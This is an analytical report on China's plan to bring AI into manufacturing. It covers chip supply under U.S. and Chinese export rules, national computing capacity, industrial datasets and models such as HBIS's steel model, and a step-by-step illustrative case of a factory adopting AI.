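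The United States licensed the export of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But the committee's records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", and *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had arrived. Almost all of the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted for the first half must therefore have been other models, or have come by routes outside Kessler's figures.

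Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 imports. By August, Chinese officials were granting import licences case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each buyer's American licence allowed up to about 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. Reuters reported in November that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each and that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. According to Reuters, Beijing is restricting imports to reduce dependence on American technology. The government had already told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, Reuters reported in November 2025.

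On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping H200-generation chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She didn't explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. That seems too low if 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong, as Reuters estimated, because it comes to $4,000 per chip and an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may not yet have counted undelivered chips as sales, or Reuters' estimate may be too high.

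Two days later, a new American rule took effect restricting the other main route to foreign chips, renting them in data centres abroad. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop Chinese users from getting around the limits on shipments. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or a Chinese parent company.

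BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of almost 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so it is hard to stay under the limit by splitting up an order. Centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS also now requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so details may change.

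Chinese and US policies now both work against Chinese AI companies. Beijing let them own H200s as long as most stayed abroad, and Washington has made it harder to use large numbers of chips there.

### What 2,592 EFLOPS means

MIIT mainly measures progress on computing power by the country's "intelligent compute", or capacity for AI work. Vice-minister Ke Jixin put it at 2,185 EFLOPS on 17 July 2026, according to the STAR Market Daily, and CCTV reported 2,592 in mid-October, a rise of about 19% in three months. At that rate, capacity would double in a year.

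One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10<sup>18</sup>) floating-point operations per second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. The number depends on how precise the arithmetic is, since an H200 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Chinese officials have usually quoted 16-bit figures, and on that basis 2,592 EFLOPS equals about 2.6 million H200s.

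IDC's shipment figures make the growth plausible. Suppliers shipped about a million accelerators per quarter in the first half of the year. If about a million chips provided the extra 407 EFLOPS, each had on average about two-fifths of an H200's computing power, which is reasonable for a mix of Chinese chips and weaker Nvidia models. This is only a rough check, because data centres take time to install the chips they buy.

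The total doesn't show how many of the chips are Chinese. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of its work. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be a million chips. If they are about as powerful as the H200, they could supply around 1,000 EFLOPS, almost two-fifths of the official total. Some of these chips may be missing from that total, since companies have good reason not to declare chips they obtained without a licence.

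Capacity figures also don't show how much computing power is used. EFLOPS figures add up what the chips could do at full speed, but a training job often gets less than half of that because the chips spend time waiting for data. A centre with 10 EFLOPS that rents out its chips half the time and runs them at 40% of full speed would do 2 EFLOPS of useful work on average. Its chips may also be in small clusters that nobody can combine to train a large model. MIIT could clear up much of this by publishing the Chinese share, the average utilisation and the size of the largest clusters. Appendix 2 already tells firms to assess their own utilisation rates.

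### Making do with fewer advanced chips

One response is to use many weaker chips in place of a few strong ones. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that year that the system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system and used about four times the electricity. China can probably supply the electricity, but the number of chips is a bigger problem. Huawei needs about three chips to match the computing power of one of Nvidia's, so this approach uses up more of the chips and memory that SMIC and the memory makers find hardest to produce.

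Larger clusters also break down more often. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure about every four and a half hours. A cluster with seven times as many weaker chips, the ratio Hart gives for the B300 and the 910C, would have one about every 38 minutes. Engineers can keep spare machines ready and save their work more often, but both take capacity away from training.

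Chinese developers used to avoid these problems by renting the newest Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where they could train models without importing any. The chips were too far away to control a furnace well, but they worked well for training. The new American rule puts this arrangement at risk. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, and that it thinks Chinese labs may move training home and keep inference overseas. That would bring home the work that Chinese chips do least well.

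The plan's Appendix 2 encourages firms to build mixed clusters, which combine different types of chip. A company that already owns Nvidia servers can add Ascend ones without replacing them. This works well when each job stays on one type of chip, such as training on Nvidia and weld inspection on Ascend. Splitting one training job between types is much harder. If half the chips finish a step in 1 second, the other half take 1.5 seconds, and all get the same amount of work, the fast half waits for a third of every step and the cluster loses 20% of its potential output. Engineers can give the fast chips more work, but they then have to maintain two sets of software and track down small differences in how the chips round numbers.

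The national scheduling platform has the same problem on a larger scale. It can direct a job to idle chips in another province, but the job will run there only if its software supports those chips. Moving the data also takes time. Small models and overnight training jobs should suit the platform best, and many factories need little more than that.

### Whether the supply target is within reach

Several analysts expect Chinese suppliers to take over most of the home market. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast in which Huawei and Cambricon gain the most, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, also expects those two companies to dominate AI servers. Recent shipments support these forecasts. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more in the first half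 of 2026 than a year earlier, and restrictions by both governments now leave customers with few alternatives. Those sales pay for the next generation of chips. Manufacturing uses such as weld cameras and kiln forecasts also don't need chips as powerful as the B300, unlike a race to build the most capable general model.

But market share is a weak test of secure supply. If Nvidia sold nothing and Chinese firms sold no more than they do today, their share would rise to well over 70%, but China would get a third fewer new chips. Li writes in the headline that Chinese chips have passed half the market but Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. SemiAnalysis's estimates also suggest that Chinese companies have made great efforts to get American chips, which they would have had less reason to do if domestic chips were good enough. Even Zhang Li of MIIT's research institute, who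 supports the plan, counts chips among China's weak points.

The disagreement is partly about which uses the supply has to be secure for. For inference in factories, the target looks achievable by the end of 2027, especially with small models that don't need HBM. It is much harder to meet for training large models, because Chinese firms would have to keep producing enough chips even if they lost access to foreign memory, machines and design software. A rising market share doesn't show that they could. Better evidence would be an Ascend chip in mass production with Chinese-made HBM, or a leading model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. The February deadline for overseas data centres will put some pressure on developers to attempt the second, because those who lose their rented Nvidia chips will have to find out how much they can do with domestic ones.

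## Building industrial datasets and models

A steelworks needs a model suited to its furnaces to make much use of computing power. Measure 2 of the plan covers the development of such models, and measure 3 covers their training data. The ministries run the data work under the name "model-data resonance" (模数共振).

### Why a general-purpose model is not enough

Steelmakers remove carbon from molten iron by blowing oxygen into it in a large vessel called a converter. The iron starts with about 4.3% carbon. For many grades of steel, the operator has to stop the blow when the carbon has fallen to around 0.05% and the temperature is close to 1,650°C. The right moment depends on the chemistry of the batch of iron, how much scrap was added and how worn the vessel is. As with the cement kiln, a general-purpose model lacks this information without the plant's records.

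Connecting the model to the plant's records solves only part of the problem. A language model has learned mostly from text and writes its answer piece by piece, while the operator quickly needs one accurate number from thousands of sensor readings. If the temperature rises by 300°C during a 16-minute blow, it rises about 19°C a minute. An answer that arrives 40 seconds late is useless because the temperature has by then risen by more than the permitted error of 12°C.

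Engineers already have part of the answer in the form of equations. Burning a kilogram of carbon to carbon monoxide takes about 0.93 cubic metres of oxygen. A 150-tonne batch with 4.3% carbon contains 6,450 kg of it, and all but 75 kg has to go, so the converter needs roughly 5,900 cubic metres. This sum is least reliable near the end of the blow, when little carbon is left and more of the oxygen burns iron instead. A small model can learn to correct it:

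predicted carbon = f(x) + g(x)

x stands for the plant's readings, f is the result from the chemistry, and g is a correction the model learns from past batches. Because g only has to account for the difference between the equation and the furnace's actual behavior, it needs fewer examples than a model trained from scratch. If engineers also limit the size of g, an unusual reading can't push the forecast far from what the chemistry allows.

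Chinese policy documents refer to the equations as "mechanisms" (机理), and Appendix 1 of the plan calls for them in several industries. In CSET's translation, petrochemical models should combine process mechanisms, expert knowledge and production data, and cement and glass makers should get "data-driven and mechanistic models". MIIT and seven other bodies repeated the idea in an October 2026 plan for basic components, materials and software. National Business Daily reported that this plan calls for merging industrial mechanisms with the models that agents use to make decisions.

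The large model does the work around the forecast, such as turning a customer's order into a target composition or finding out what operators did the last time a batch went wrong. The plan calls for a "cloud-edge-devices" system, which divides the work by how fast the answer has to come. In a steelworks it might look like this:

| Place | What runs there | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud data centre | Training; a large model that plans orders across several plants | Minutes to days |
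| Local server ("edge") | A small model that forecasts carbon and temperature during the blow | About a second |
| Machine ("device") | A controller that moves the oxygen pipe and the valves | A fraction of a second |

If its cloud connection fails, the plant loses its planning assistant but can still finish the batch. In June 2026, seven ministries again called for firms to develop and install large industrial models alongside small specialised ones, according to the Securities Times.

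### Model-data resonance in order

MIIT and the National Data Administration launched the programme with a joint notice in April 2026. It covers 20 industries or fields, including steel, petrochemicals and non-ferrous metals, and the two bodies want a working cycle between data, models and uses to have "basically" formed by the end of 2026, according to 证券时报's *两部门发文实施2026年“模数共振”行动* (2026), a Xinhua report in the Securities Times. The programme's name, 模数共振 ("model-data resonance"), joins the first characters of the Chinese words for model and data. Tang (2026), in *New AI Model-data Resonance Initiative Launched*, explains it as "the point where a theoretical model aligns perfectly with observed physical data". The notice uses the term more simply, to mean that factory data should improve the models and using the models should produce more data.

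Factories record far more data than anyone can clean, so the work begins with a list of the data that models need. The plan calls this "drawing out data by means of models". Beijing's economy and information technology bureau has published such a list, *高质量数据集需求清单*, which gives the intended use, contents and required quality of each dataset. One entry, for training robot hands, specifies joint positions, video, three-dimensional scans and touch readings at 30 or more frames a second. The sensors' clocks must agree to within 16 milliseconds, about half the length of a frame at the minimum frame rate. That entry is detailed enough for a supplier to build to, but others are much looser, and one gives its quality requirement as "accuracy 99%" without naming the task.

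The next step is to build an industry-wide dataset of what officials call "general knowledge" (通识) data. For steel, this might include equipment manuals, national standards, fault reports and typical operating ranges, which most steelmakers need and few would consider secret. Someone must then label the data, and much of it requires a person who knows the process. The April draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), which the agency finalised in June, proposes that a model label the data first and a person correct the result. It also proposes a register of certified experts for the harder cases.

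Developers can then train the industry model. They usually start from a general-purpose model, since it already handles Chinese and basic chemistry, and train it further on the industry's documents. Sensor readings often need a separate model because they are long series of numbers. An MIIT official told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that the industry model should be a reusable base for the whole industry, so that steelmakers don't each have to pay for their own.

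The next type of dataset covers a single use and is called "specialised knowledge" (专识) data. For the converter, each record would hold the readings from one blow and the carbon and temperature that the plant measured at the end. A converter that makes 30 batches a day produces about 11,000 such records a year, but if one grade of steel makes up 1% of production, only about 110 of them cover that grade. The National Data Administration suggests filling such gaps with data from simulations. This helps if the equations behind the simulation are good, but plants often want a model because they lack good equations, and in that case the simulated data can be misleading.

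In Foshan, the LED maker NationStar Optoelectronics uses AI software from the Guangzhou company SIE to adjust its production line. LEDs from one batch differ slightly in colour and brightness, so the factory sorts them into bins, and the software helps it make more LEDs that fall into the most valuable bins. SIE also told the 21st Century Business Herald that its defect analysis has replaced most of the manual rechecking of inspection images. For this to work, the company first had to bring data from the factory's production, quality and scheduling systems into one format.

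Finally, the plant feeds new data back to the developers. Officials call this cycle a flywheel, but it doesn't sustain itself. A good converter model keeps the furnace within a narrow range, so the new records contain less and less about what happens outside it. The plant also has to keep measuring the steel, because a model trained on its own forecasts will repeat its mistakes. And if the software supplier uses one steelmaker's data to improve its product, that steelmaker's competitors may benefit. The National Data Administration's draft would separate the rights to hold, use and trade data, which could give the supplier and the steelmaker a basis for a contract.

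It is unclear whether every industry needs the shared model in the middle of this sequence. The case for it is strongest for small firms, which can't afford to build a model or don't have enough data. But experts interviewed by the 21st Century Business Herald advised Guangdong to avoid large, all-embracing models and build light ones for particular processes. The joint notice includes no direct funding for either approach. Under it, successful regions and firms are to receive preference in other policies and projects, and local authorities are asked to provide money.

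### Getting firms to pool their data

A month before the joint notice, MIIT had started another programme, the industrial data foundation campaign (工业数据筑基行动). China Policy's *MIIT launches initiative to address data infrastructure bottlenecks* describes the problem it addresses: China has an abundance of industrial data, but poor coordination between firms, platforms and regions makes much of it unusable for training. MIIT's answer is to have companies form consortia. According to China Electronics News, four kinds of organisation can lead one:

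- large firms in industries such as steel and cars, which can bring in their suppliers and customers
- operators of industrial internet platforms and data centres
- manufacturing clusters
- cities in a national pilot scheme for digitising small and medium-sized firms

The consortia are to produce shared data platforms, technical standards and transferable datasets by the end of 2026. The foundation campaign is meant to supply the datasets and model-data resonance to connect them to models, but officials could count one dataset under both, as with the industrial internet plan.

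Jiangsu's more concrete version, *关于组织开展江苏省工业和信息化领域行业高质量数据集建设先行先试工作的通知*, calls for each consortium to build four "libraries", for raw data, data tools, standards and finished datasets, plus a platform to serve them. The raw data should include machine readings, work orders, manuals and patents. But a consortium needs only two members, so a manufacturer and its software supplier could qualify without sharing anything with a competitor. Jiangsu has given its consortia until June 2027, six months after the national deadline.

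The provinces joined model-data resonance gradually. Taiyuan Daily reported in late June that Shanxi had started its version, which has five main tasks, compared with seven in the national notice, and includes coal among its priority industries. Beijing released its plan on 3 July at a forum where partners also launched four joint AI projects. Beijing Daily reported that these concern water management, a park, healthcare and a robot guide for a government service hall, which shows how easily the work drifts away from factories. In Guangdong, several cities have opened "model-data workshops" where companies can work on data and models together.

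On 31 August, four months before the cycle was supposed to be in place, MIIT was still asking AI service companies to form teams for model-data resonance, Yicai reported. The ministries will probably be able to declare that the cycle has "basically" formed, because they can point to plants like NationStar's and the target has no number. MIIT did promise indicators and staged reviews for the seven tasks, and publishing the results would be much more informative than such a declaration.

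The 21st Century Business Herald reports that only about 23% of manufacturers' AI projects made a profit at scale in 2025, which suggests the cycle is far from normal. The figure deserves little weight because the newspaper cites only unnamed "industry statistics" and does not define profit. It is consistent with the statement by CAICT's vice-president that nearly half of AI scenarios have stalled at the pilot stage, since some of those that got further will also lose money.

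### HBIS and the 90% hit rate

The most detailed account of the whole cycle comes from HBIS, a state-owned steelmaker in Hebei and one of the world's largest. Liu Pengpeng, Yuan Lipeng and Wu Xinguang described its work in September 2026 for the provincial news site Great Wall Net.

At its Tangsteel subsidiary, HBIS collects readings from the controllers on its machines and from the computers that supervise each process. Most readings go straight to a central data platform, and special devices collect data from equipment that can't connect. Staff then check that the readings are valid and standardize them. HBIS used the data to train a steel model called Weisaibo (威赛博), whose second version combines a large model with small ones and covers planning, scheduling and control.

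The converter is its showpiece. Operators used to estimate when a batch was ready, take a sample and adjust. Now they enter the grade of steel they want and press a button. The system blows the oxygen, takes the sample, checks the composition and temperature, and adjusts as the readings come in. A batch takes about half an hour.

HBIS says Weisaibo has raised the "endpoint hit rate" of the company's converters to 90% and cut the time to develop high-end steel sheet for cars from six months to three. Nobody outside HBIS appears to have checked these figures.

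The hit rate normally means the share of batches that finish within the permitted range of carbon and temperature. A miss costs money because the crew has to blow oxygen again or cool the steel, which takes time and wears out the vessel. HBIS gives no earlier rate to compare with its 90%. A rise from 80% would have halved its misses, but a rise from 88% would have changed very little. The width of the permitted range matters just as much, since any plant can raise its hit rate by accepting a wider one. Steelmakers had computer-controlled converters long before large models existed, so some of the improvement may have come from better sensors and ordinary automation.

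The figure for car steel is more informative because it includes a baseline, though it depends on what counts as development. A model can help engineers choose a composition and a rolling temperature with fewer trials, but it can't do much to shorten a carmaker's own tests of the sheet. The saving is plausible if the three months end when HBIS has a sample that meets the specification, but it would be remarkable if they end with the carmaker's approval.

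Baowu, China's largest steelmaker, built a control system for blast furnaces on Huawei's Pangu model. *厘清行业大模型突破方向* (2026), a commentary in the Economic Daily, reports that the system saves 2 kg of fuel per tonne of iron and more than 10 million yuan a year per furnace. These figures are consistent. A large furnace makes about 3 million tonnes of iron a year, so it would save 6,000 tonnes of fuel, worth 10.2 million yuan at around 1,700 yuan a tonne. The saving is well under 1% of the fuel a blast furnace uses, as one would expect in a process that engineers have been improving for more than a century.

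### What went wrong in Hebei

HBIS's plants in Tangshan, Handan and Shijiazhuang have different equipment and computer systems, so they record different variables for the same process, at different levels of precision and at different intervals. If one plant logs a temperature every second and another every minute, a model trained on the first plant's data will be missing 59 of every 60 readings at the second. Staff can average the first plant's data to match, but that removes the detail that made it valuable. Lai Bowen, who manages AI at HBIS's digital subsidiary, called cleaning up the group's data a systematic project that needs continuing investment. Building an industry-wide dataset would require the same work across rival companies.

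In many companies, the people who prepare data work separately from those who train models. Qin Cuiya of CAICT's Hebei institute told Great Wall Net that data departments build datasets without considering what a model needs, while model departments complain that they lack good data. Each has its own performance targets. A data team required to deliver a set number of datasets can meet its target with tables that nobody uses, and the national target of 100 datasets could encourage the same behaviour. To address this, the plan would have firms appoint chief data officers and bring the two kinds of work together.

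The third obstacle is secrecy, which may be the hardest to overcome because companies have good reasons for it. The settings that let a steelmaker produce better sheet steel for cars than its rivals are also the data that would be most useful for an industry model. Lai said that a company can buy computing power and train a model but can't buy core data. A firm that believes this has little reason to share its own data.

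One technical solution is for each steelmaker to keep its data on its own servers, train a copy of the model there, and send only the changes to the model to a coordinator, who combines them. The National Data Administration wants more of this kind of "privacy-preserving computing", along with "trusted data spaces", platforms where owners control who uses their data and for what. These methods reduce the risk but do not remove it, because the changes to a model can reveal something about the data behind them. China Southern Power Grid already runs a trusted data space. According to the Economic Daily commentary, the space has more than 190 members and over 160 data sources, and offers eight categories of high-quality datasets. An easier solution is to share the manuals and fault reports and keep the recipes private, which is roughly how the programme divides general from specialised data.

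SIE's manager described similar trouble for suppliers, telling the 21st Century Business Herald that solutions are hard to copy between factories because the quality of companies' data varies so much and each process takes expert knowledge. In the Economic Daily in August, Zhang Shichang and Liang Dazhuo called for common rules on industrial data to deal with this. Such rules would help most with new equipment, since old machines will keep producing the data they were designed to record.

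Hebei nevertheless has 65 large industrial models and 84 uses of large models, according to Great Wall Net. If every use relied on one of those 65, the average would be 1.3 uses per model, so most of them probably serve a single purpose and perhaps a single company. For 2027, the province is targeting only four or five leading industrial models, along with ten high-quality industrial datasets.

### 120,000 datasets and a target of 100

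The manufacturing plan's target is 100 high-quality datasets by the end of 2027. In July 2026, Yu Ying, deputy head of the National Data Administration, announced that China had built more than 120,000 by June. That is more than 1,200 times the target, but the two figures may not be comparable.

Part of the explanation is that translators render two different Chinese words as "industrial". The plan's target is for 工业, which means industry in the sense of factories and mines. The National Data Administration's policy is about 行业, which means any line of business, and its draft includes tourism, finance and school teaching. Yu's total therefore covers the whole economy, and only some of those datasets would be useful to a manufacturer.

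The threshold for "high-quality" matters even more. The agency's draft defines such a dataset as one that people have processed, that can train a model directly and that makes the model or its applications work better. An owner can easily claim all three. The other figures that Yu gave, which China Industry News reported, show how the number falls as the conditions get stricter:

| What officials counted | Number |
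|---|---|
| High-quality datasets built, all sectors | More than 120,000 |
| Datasets on offer in the national management system | 1,433 |
| Datasets that have gone through the new national quality tests | 12 |
| The plan's target for manufacturing | 100 |

About one dataset in 84 was on the national system, and one in 10,000 had been through the tests. The system only opened in April, and some owners may never want to offer their data to others, so the second figure will understate how many good datasets exist, but the first must overstate it. Local governments' own targets add to the confusion. Chongqing's plan for digitising the city, *重庆市推进城市全域数字化转型行动计划* (2026), sets a target of 5,000 high-quality datasets by 2027, 50 times the national target for manufacturing.

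The volume of data is also a weak indicator of its usefulness. Yu put the total at 1,565 petabytes, or about 13 terabytes per dataset. A plant's inspection cameras could produce that much video in a few months, nearly all of it showing good products, while a complete record of converter blows might fit on a laptop and be far more useful.

The new tests are an improvement because testers check the data for errors and then use it with a reference model to see whether it is useful for training. The second step can identify datasets that are clean but useless. By July, twelve datasets with a total of 45.6 million records had been tested, and under the draft policy, a single evaluation would be recognized nationwide. The target of 100 industrial datasets by the end of 2027 has almost certainly been met already if MIIT accepts owners' descriptions of their data, but meeting it would take a large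 increase in testing if only datasets that pass count.

### Which general-purpose models factories use

The plan's target is three to five general-purpose models in deep use, but it doesn't name them. The Economic Daily commentary, which draws on MIIT's list of typical cases, identifies two general-purpose models that companies have built on. Baowu has used Huawei's Pangu, and the platform company Lingyang has based an industrial model on Spark, from the speech-technology company iFlytek. Haier's industrial model, Tianzhi, is used for more than 40 purposes in nine industries and comes with over 4,700 mechanism models, but the commentary doesn't identify a general-purpose model that it is built on.

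So the goal looks within reach if a few well-known customers are enough, but less so if their use must be "deep". According to the same commentary, companies mostly apply large models to voice interaction, after-sales service and product inspection, and much less to optimising production, scheduling or coordinating suppliers. This is sensible for managers, since a wrong answer from a service chatbot does less harm than a wrong setting on a furnace. A list of factories using Pangu or Spark would therefore be weak evidence that either model affects what the factories make.

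The Hebei company Wenzhun Zhineng has developed a general-purpose model called Jishu (极数) that works with tables of numbers, the form most factory data takes, rather than language. The company has checked it on more than 800 datasets from different industries. In March, the province chose eight uses for it, including managing energy in steelworks and tuning chemical processes, and had finished testing most of them by September. If a model like this works at a new plant with little extra training, the plant may not need as large a dataset of its own.

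### Testing the industry models

Buyers have little independent evidence to help them choose a model. The main tester is CAICT, whose centre in Baoding, Hebei, runs industry models through several rounds of a benchmark called Fangsheng (方升). By September 2026 it had tested 25 models from the province, in fields including steel, chemicals and healthcare. Qin argues that experience and expert meetings aren't enough to judge whether a model is good, and her centre passes its findings to developers so they can fix weaknesses. Great Wall Net's account gives no scores, so buyers can't tell from it which models did well or whether any failed.

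CAICT is independent of most of the companies it tests, but it belongs to MIIT, which has to show that the plan is working. That is a reason to publish the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Besides the plan's regular rankings, the joint notice calls for an evaluation system for models in particular industries and special settings. In July, the Economic Daily commentary was still calling for a certification system and for standards on performance, safety and explainability, which suggests that the work was still incomplete.

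A useful and fairly simple test of a converter model would compare its forecasts with the carbon and temperature measured at a plant whose data the developers had never seen. Testers would run the plant's existing control software on the same batches, since a buyer would be paying for an improvement on it. They would report results separately for rare grades of steel, where a model with only a hundred or so examples is most likely to fail. HBIS could supply much of this evidence by training a model on data from its converters at Tangshan and testing it on those at Handan.

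## Introducing AI in one factory, step by step

A steelmaker as large as HBIS can build its own models. Most manufacturers will buy a model and fit it to their plant, and the articles of Appendix 2 take them through this in roughly the order of a real project. Suppose a firm presses 10,000 metal brackets a day for carmakers and wants to use AI. (All figures for this firm are illustrative.)

### Assessing the firm and picking the first uses

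The bracket maker would begin by grading itself against existing standards for data management, intelligent manufacturing and digital transformation. The national standard for intelligent manufacturing has five levels. A firm at the first level has started to plan, and by the third its machines and software share data. Managers can have their own staff do the grading or pay outsiders. Staff know the machines, but have a reason to grade generously if a good result brings a title or a subsidy. Whoever does the grading, managers can check it by asking for last month's readings from a single press, matched with the inspection results for the brackets it made. If that takes three weeks, even a plant with a good grade isn't ready for a model that predicts defects.

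The ministries also want the firm to do an economic analysis and a risk assessment before it decides what it needs AI for. Sometimes the results should end the project. For example, if a worn die causes most of the scrap, a new die will cost less than an AI model.

For the first uses of AI, article 2 puts business management and product design ahead of pilot testing (small trial runs before full production) and production itself. The article gives no reason for this order, but there are good ones. Orders, contracts and drawings are usually digital already, so the firm needs no new sensors, and general-purpose models handle text well without special training. Mistakes also do less damage. An engineer can delete a bad design for a bracket, while a wrong setting on a press can ruin hours of output before anyone notices.

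Workers in Japan's machinery industry have started in much the same place. *Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* found that 34% of them used AI at the end of 2025, and that research and development accounted for the largest share of the jobs involved. On average, users applied it to 12% of their tasks, did those tasks 20% more efficiently, and became 4% more productive overall. The overall gain is higher than 12% of 20%, or 2.4%, presumably because heavier users gained more per task. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the gain is about 1.4%.

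The argument for using AI in production straight away is that manufacturers spend far more on materials and energy than on drawings. At Xinxing Ductile Iron Pipes in Hebei, a model that chooses the mix of coals has cut the cost of coke by 9.4 yuan a tonne, the company's head told China Daily (2025). On a million tonnes a year, that would save 9.4 million yuan. If the bracket maker still uses AI only for reports and emails after two years, it has probably got stuck at the first stage.

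### Connecting machines, software and data

Article 3 covers "dumb" equipment (哑设备), meaning machines that produce no digital data, and "dumb" job positions (哑岗位), where people's work leaves no digital record. The bracket maker has three options for an old press. It can clip on sensors for vibration and electric current, which is cheap and needs little downtime, but the readings show only that the motor is working harder, not why. It can read the press's own controller, if there is one and the manufacturer allows it. Or it can buy a new press, which gives the best data but makes sense only when the old one is nearly worn out. Whichever it picks, someone has to check the readings, because a sensor that has shown exactly the same value for a week is probably broken.

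Workers at Delong Steel, also in Hebei, couldn't inspect steel strip by eye because it came off the line too fast. When customers complained about flaws, the company often paid compensation because it couldn't trace the cause. According to Hebei Daily's *AI当“质检员”，带钢告别“摸黑生产”* (2026), six cameras now photograph both surfaces of the strip at three frames a second and take about 1,200 images of each coil. If each camera works at that rate, a coil passes in just over a minute.

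The next article covers control software, such as the system that tracks which order is on which machine and the one that adjusts valves and motors. A firm can add a separate program that reads data from the old software, or replace the software with a version that has AI built in. The add-on doesn't change the working system, and the firm can turn it off if it causes trouble. Replacing the software lets the model change settings directly, but the plant usually has to stop while engineers install and test the new version. If operators are copying numbers by hand from the AI's screen to the machine's, that is a sign that the add-on has reached its limit, because they will eventually mistype one.

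For data, the ministries suggest that each company build three "libraries": one for technical principles and drawings, one for simulations, and one for experience, such as past failures and good practice. Baotou Steel in Inner Mongolia has been building the third kind. Its veteran converter operators label images of the furnace flame frame by frame so that a model can learn what they see in it, according to *在包头，AI可以炼钢了！你敢信？* (2026), a report by the city's media centre.

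The main choice is whether to organise all the company's data first or only the data needed for the first use of AI. Nanjing Daily's *大模型“进”高炉，老行当“炼”出新精彩* (2026) reports that Nanjing Steel began organising all its data years before it had a large model, and now has more than 95% of its core data in one store. That made later models easier to build, and the company now has over 300. Delong collected data for one purpose, and its team spent three months labelling 200,000 photographs of 23 kinds of defect. A small firm will usually do better with Delong's approach, because it finds out sooner whether the data is useful. But each new project may then have to start again with its own labels and file formats, which is why article 7 calls for firms to set common data standards early.

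### Renting computing power or buying it

The ministries encourage most firms to rent computing power from a cloud service and add to it in stages. They say buying servers can make sense for a firm with good digital systems and very sensitive data.

How much the firm will use the server matters as much as secrecy. Suppose a server costs 1.2 million yuan, lasts four years and needs 100,000 yuan a year for power and upkeep. It then costs 400,000 yuan a year, used or not. If a similar server rents for 100 yuan an hour, buying is cheaper above 4,000 hours a year, or 46% of the time. Two weeks of training would cost only 33,600 yuan to rent. An inspection system that needs the whole server for 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, would use 4,800 hours, so buying would be cheaper.

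The electronics company TCL chose to own its computing power at a new air-conditioner plant in Guangzhou. China Daily's *AI boosts China's smart manufacturing pivot* (2026) describes a computing centre with 106 server cabinets, which collects data from 32,000 sensors and runs more than 2,000 AI agents. TCL could plan the centre and the machines together because it was building the plant from scratch, at a cost of nearly 2 billion yuan. An older factory that built a similar centre before connecting its machines would have little use for the servers. The warning sign is low server use if a factory owns its computing power, or a monthly bill that rises faster than the work done if it rents.

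### Setting the measures before choosing the model

Under Article 13, a firm should decide how to measure success before it picks a model. The ministries suggest different measures for each type of use, and most of these measures can mislead a manager who looks at only one.

| Type of use | Measures in Appendix 2 | How a weak system could still look good |
|---|---|---|
| Research and design | Design revisions in a given time; number of designs produced; share that engineers adopt | It produces hundreds of designs that nobody wants |
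| Pilot testing | Efficiency of simulation and modelling; share of test indicators covered | It runs fast because it leaves out the difficult physics |
| Production | Overall optimisation efficiency; pass rate; missed warnings; false alarms | It passes more parts by overlooking defects |
| Marketing and service | Share of enquiries that lead to sales; response times | It answers at once, but wrongly |
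| Operation and maintenance | Accuracy of failure predictions; fall in maintenance costs | It always predicts that nothing will break |

The last row shows a common mistake. If a pump fails on one day in 1,000, a program that never predicts a failure is 99.9% accurate but useless.

The firm compares models only after this. A mature product, which Appendix 2 recommends, is less likely to stop the line. A newer one may be much better, especially since general-purpose models are improving so fast. The firm can limit the risk of choosing a newer model by keeping its data and test parts in a form that works with any supplier's model. It should test each candidate on its own brackets, including some that the supplier has never seen, because a model that ranks first in public tests may still perform poorly on shiny metal.

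### Why a good inspection camera can flag mostly good parts

Suppose 1% of the 10,000 brackets are defective. The camera system misses 2% of the defective ones and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones.

The system catches 98 of the 100 defective brackets and misses two. It also wrongly flags 3% of the 9,900 good brackets, which is 297. Of the 395 brackets it flags, about three in four are therefore good. The second column shows the results if the false-alarm rate is cut to 0.5% and the rate of missed defects stays the same.

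| Per day | 3% false alarms | 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Defective brackets caught | 98 | 98 |
| Defective brackets missed | 2 | 2 |
| Good brackets flagged | 297 | about 50 |
| Good brackets as a share of all flagged | 75% | 34% |
| Time to recheck flagged brackets, at a minute each | 6.6 hours | 2.5 hours |

In general, with a defect rate d, a missed-defect rate m and a false-alarm rate f:

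share of flagged parts that are good = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − m)d]

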